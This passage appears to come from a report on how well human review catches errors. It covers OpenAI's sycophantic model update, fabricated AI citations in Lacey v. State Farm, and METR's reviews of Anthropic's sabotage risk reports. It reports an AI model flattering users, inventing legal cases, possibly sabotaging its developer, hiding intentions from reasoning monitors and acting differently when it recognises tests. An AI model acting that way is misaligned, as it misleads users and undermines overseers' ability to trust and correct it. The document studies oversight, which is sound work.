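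The update had been through several kinds of review, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes:

- Standard test sets measured skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, looking for problems that the measurements might miss.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users.
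- An A/B test gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing model.

OpenAI's test results for the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some staff testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in its launch process measured it. The company released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), commenting from outside the company, thought its biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

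The favourable measurements were also less independent of the training than they looked. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. Users were the reviewers here, and if training selects for their approval, a test that measures their approval will not expose the problem. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the sycophancy, so the ratings may be only part of the explanation.

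The staff testers judged the model against OpenAI's published principles for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy. Their unease was vague, but it was the only evidence in the review that did not depend on users' approval or on tests designed for other problems.

Whether OpenAI should have acted on that unease depends on how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI does not report that rate. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers sense something wrong with 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 25% chance of being seriously flawed. That may be too low to justify cancelling the launch, but it is high enough to justify a few more days of testing. OpenAI describes its choice as launching or withholding the update, but it could also have asked the testers which conversations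 had bothered them and looked for what those conversations had in common.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes give testers' warnings a formal place in the decision, but managers must still decide when a tester's vague concern is strong enough to stop a launch.

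### Citations that two law firms left unchecked

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), an insurance case in a federal court in California, nobody raised a warning before filing because nobody had checked the incorrect material. The court record contains sworn statements from three of the plaintiff's lawyers, so we can trace what each of them took for granted.

Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A partner at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for a trial, used AI tools to research an outline for a ten-page brief. He sent the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. An associate there drafted the brief, and a K&L Gates partner commented on it. The Ellis George partner then approved the revised draft, and his firm took responsibility for filing it on 14 April 2025.

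| Lawyer | What he checked before filing | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis George partner, who wrote the outline | The draft's content, but not its citations | The lawyers drafting the brief would check the citations |
| K&L Gates associate, who drafted the brief | The cases he had found himself | Someone had already checked the outline's citations |
| K&L Gates partner, who commented on the draft | The main request and the factual examples | The final steps before filing would include a citation check |

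About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. No one had reviewed the outline's citations, although an outsider who saw the lawyers' emails might have counted three reviews. Each assumption was understandable on its own. The associate had previously worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards, much as the second reviewer in Lijo's model trusts the first.

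K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using such AI tools unless they had been trained. This rule covered its own staff's research, but an outline from another firm could still contain AI-generated citations.

The special master was the first person known to have looked up the faulty citations. He was a retired judge the court had appointed to handle a dispute over the insurer's confidential documents. He found the brief persuasive and wanted to read some of the decisions it cited, but one did not exist and another did not contain the passage the brief quoted. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. on the day of filing.

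About two hours later, they filed a revised brief that dealt with those two citations but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The associate's covering email said the two references had been "inadvertently included". The K&L Gates partner later said he had realised by then that any citation check had gone wrong, but had thought the problem was probably limited to the two citations the special master had identified.

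It was unlikely that only two citations in the brief were wrong, because the special master had found both by looking up only some of the 27. If he had picked six at random, the chance of including both would have been about 4%. His selection wasn't random, since he looked for decisions that strongly supported the plaintiff, and invented cases may be especially likely to do so. Still, finding two wrong citations in a partial check was a good reason to check them all.

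The lawyers did so only after the special master ordered them to explain the errors under oath and review every citation. All three submitted the same list of ten corrections, a few of which only fixed page numbers. The Ellis George partner said he had compared his findings with his colleagues', so the matching lists are not three independent confirmations that the other citations were right.

The special master struck the plaintiff's briefs on the issue, denied her request for access to documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He called the episode "a collective debacle" and did not penalise individual lawyers. He also wrote that he had almost included the false material in a judicial order. He avoided this because he had access to a legal database and was interested enough to look up the citations, which should have been the lawyers' job.

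### Outside reviews of a developer's safety reports

Anthropic has written reports on the risk that an AI model will sabotage its developer's work. It defines this as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Reviewers cannot settle how likely sabotage is by checking a database. METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the reports.

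METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review of it, and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions and answer follow-up questions.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to find an error. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions might learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have found this error from the report alone and relied on Anthropic to recheck its records.

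The second full review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records a faster exchange:

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft at the start of the official review | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 |
| Last draft reviewed | 26 October 2025 | 3 March 2026 |
| Effect of revisions on METR's objections | From 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 and 3 | 6 minor and 2 significant removed |
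| Objections left | 9 minor and 3 significant | 9 minor and 6 significant |
| METR's view of the risk | Low | Very low but not negligible |

METR calls an objection significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. Neither review contains an objection serious enough to change that conclusion. The counts for the two years do not measure quality, because the reports made different claims. Some of the objections remaining in 2025 were also new, so the totals understate how many of the original ones Anthropic had dealt with.

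METR (2026) published reviews of both the February and March drafts of the Opus 4.6 report, and recommends the first review because it assesses the report as METR originally received it. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which weaknesses the developer fixed only after METR pointed them out. Several were unclear claims or missing steps in an argument, and fixing those makes the report more convincing without making the model safer.

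#### A survey that became unanimous

The Opus 4.6 report relied partly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees to show that the model's abilities were limited. According to the report, none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR points out that three had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

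The respondents who first gave the worrying answer may have misunderstood the question. But METR thinks the follow-up may have pressured them, and says it cannot judge how much without a fuller description. If Anthropic went back only to those respondents, the number of worrying answers could only fall. Asking all 16 to explain their answers would have been a fairer check. Without that, the unanimous result could mean only that the respondents came to agree, not that their answer is correct.

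METR made a similar objection to survey evidence in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its later review of another Anthropic report. METR added that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

#### What METR still disputed

METR disagreed mainly with Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, the set of tests and investigations meant to detect dangerous goals. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios, and METR expects that models can recognise these and may behave differently in them. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. The report relied on this assessment for three of its eight routes to catastrophe, so a weakness in it reduced METR's confidence in the conclusions about all three. This is an example of the correlated evidence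 described earlier.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. The lawyers in *Lacey* could likewise have inferred from their first two bad citations that others might be wrong.

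METR nevertheless agreed with the report's conclusion. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model before the review was finished, so a reviewer asked to approve the model before release would have had a weaker case.

#### Access and authority

METR reviewed models that were already in use, so it could not stop their release. It could influence Anthropic by asking questions and publishing its disagreements, but Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the 2026 review. Anthropic did not use the veto, though METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how the model differed from its predecessor. METR wants future agreements to let a developer redact sensitive information but not block a whole review.

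Reviewers with access to a company could not always verify its claims. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computation behind its models had grown. METR also planned to check the company's written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by publication. It had found no substantial inconsistencies.

A reviewer that depends on the developer can still be useful. METR accepted a confidentiality agreement that restricted it, and in return it saw the unpublished details that led to the correction about training. A fully independent reviewer, working only from public documents, could not have asked for those details. A reviewer in METR's position can find honest mistakes, as its correspondence with Anthropic shows, but it would have much less chance of finding something that a developer had decided to hide.

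### Why published cases give no rates

Case reports can only cover errors that someone noticed. OpenAI's failure came to light because users complained and staff watched how people used the model, and the one in *Lacey* because a judge looked up some citations. If he hadn't checked them, the brief would have seemed like a routine success.

Published cases can make reviewers look better or worse than they are. Suppose reviewers face 1,000 serious errors and catch 900. Catches are rarely newsworthy, so perhaps nine become public, while people later discover and report 20 of the 100 misses. A reader of these 29 cases would think that review fails about 69% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Now suppose reviewers catch only 500 of the 1,000 errors, organisations publicise 50 of those catches, and only 10 of the 500 misses become public. Review would then seem to fail about 17% of the time,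 when the true figure is 50%.

The people who write case reports also have a stake in how those reports are received. OpenAI and AISI investigated themselves. The lawyers in *Lacey* were facing sanctions when they wrote their statements, although they wrote under oath and admitted serious failings. Anthropic could have blocked METR's 2026 review, so the published review's broad agreement with Anthropic is weak evidence about what an unfavourable review would have said or whether anyone would have seen it.

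These reports seldom include the totals needed to calculate how often human review succeeds. AISI gives the number of runs in which an agent misbehaved, which measures the agents' conduct rather than the reviewers' success. To estimate how well maintainers detect malicious code, AISI would need to know how many malicious changes they had received and how many they had accepted, including any that still look harmless.
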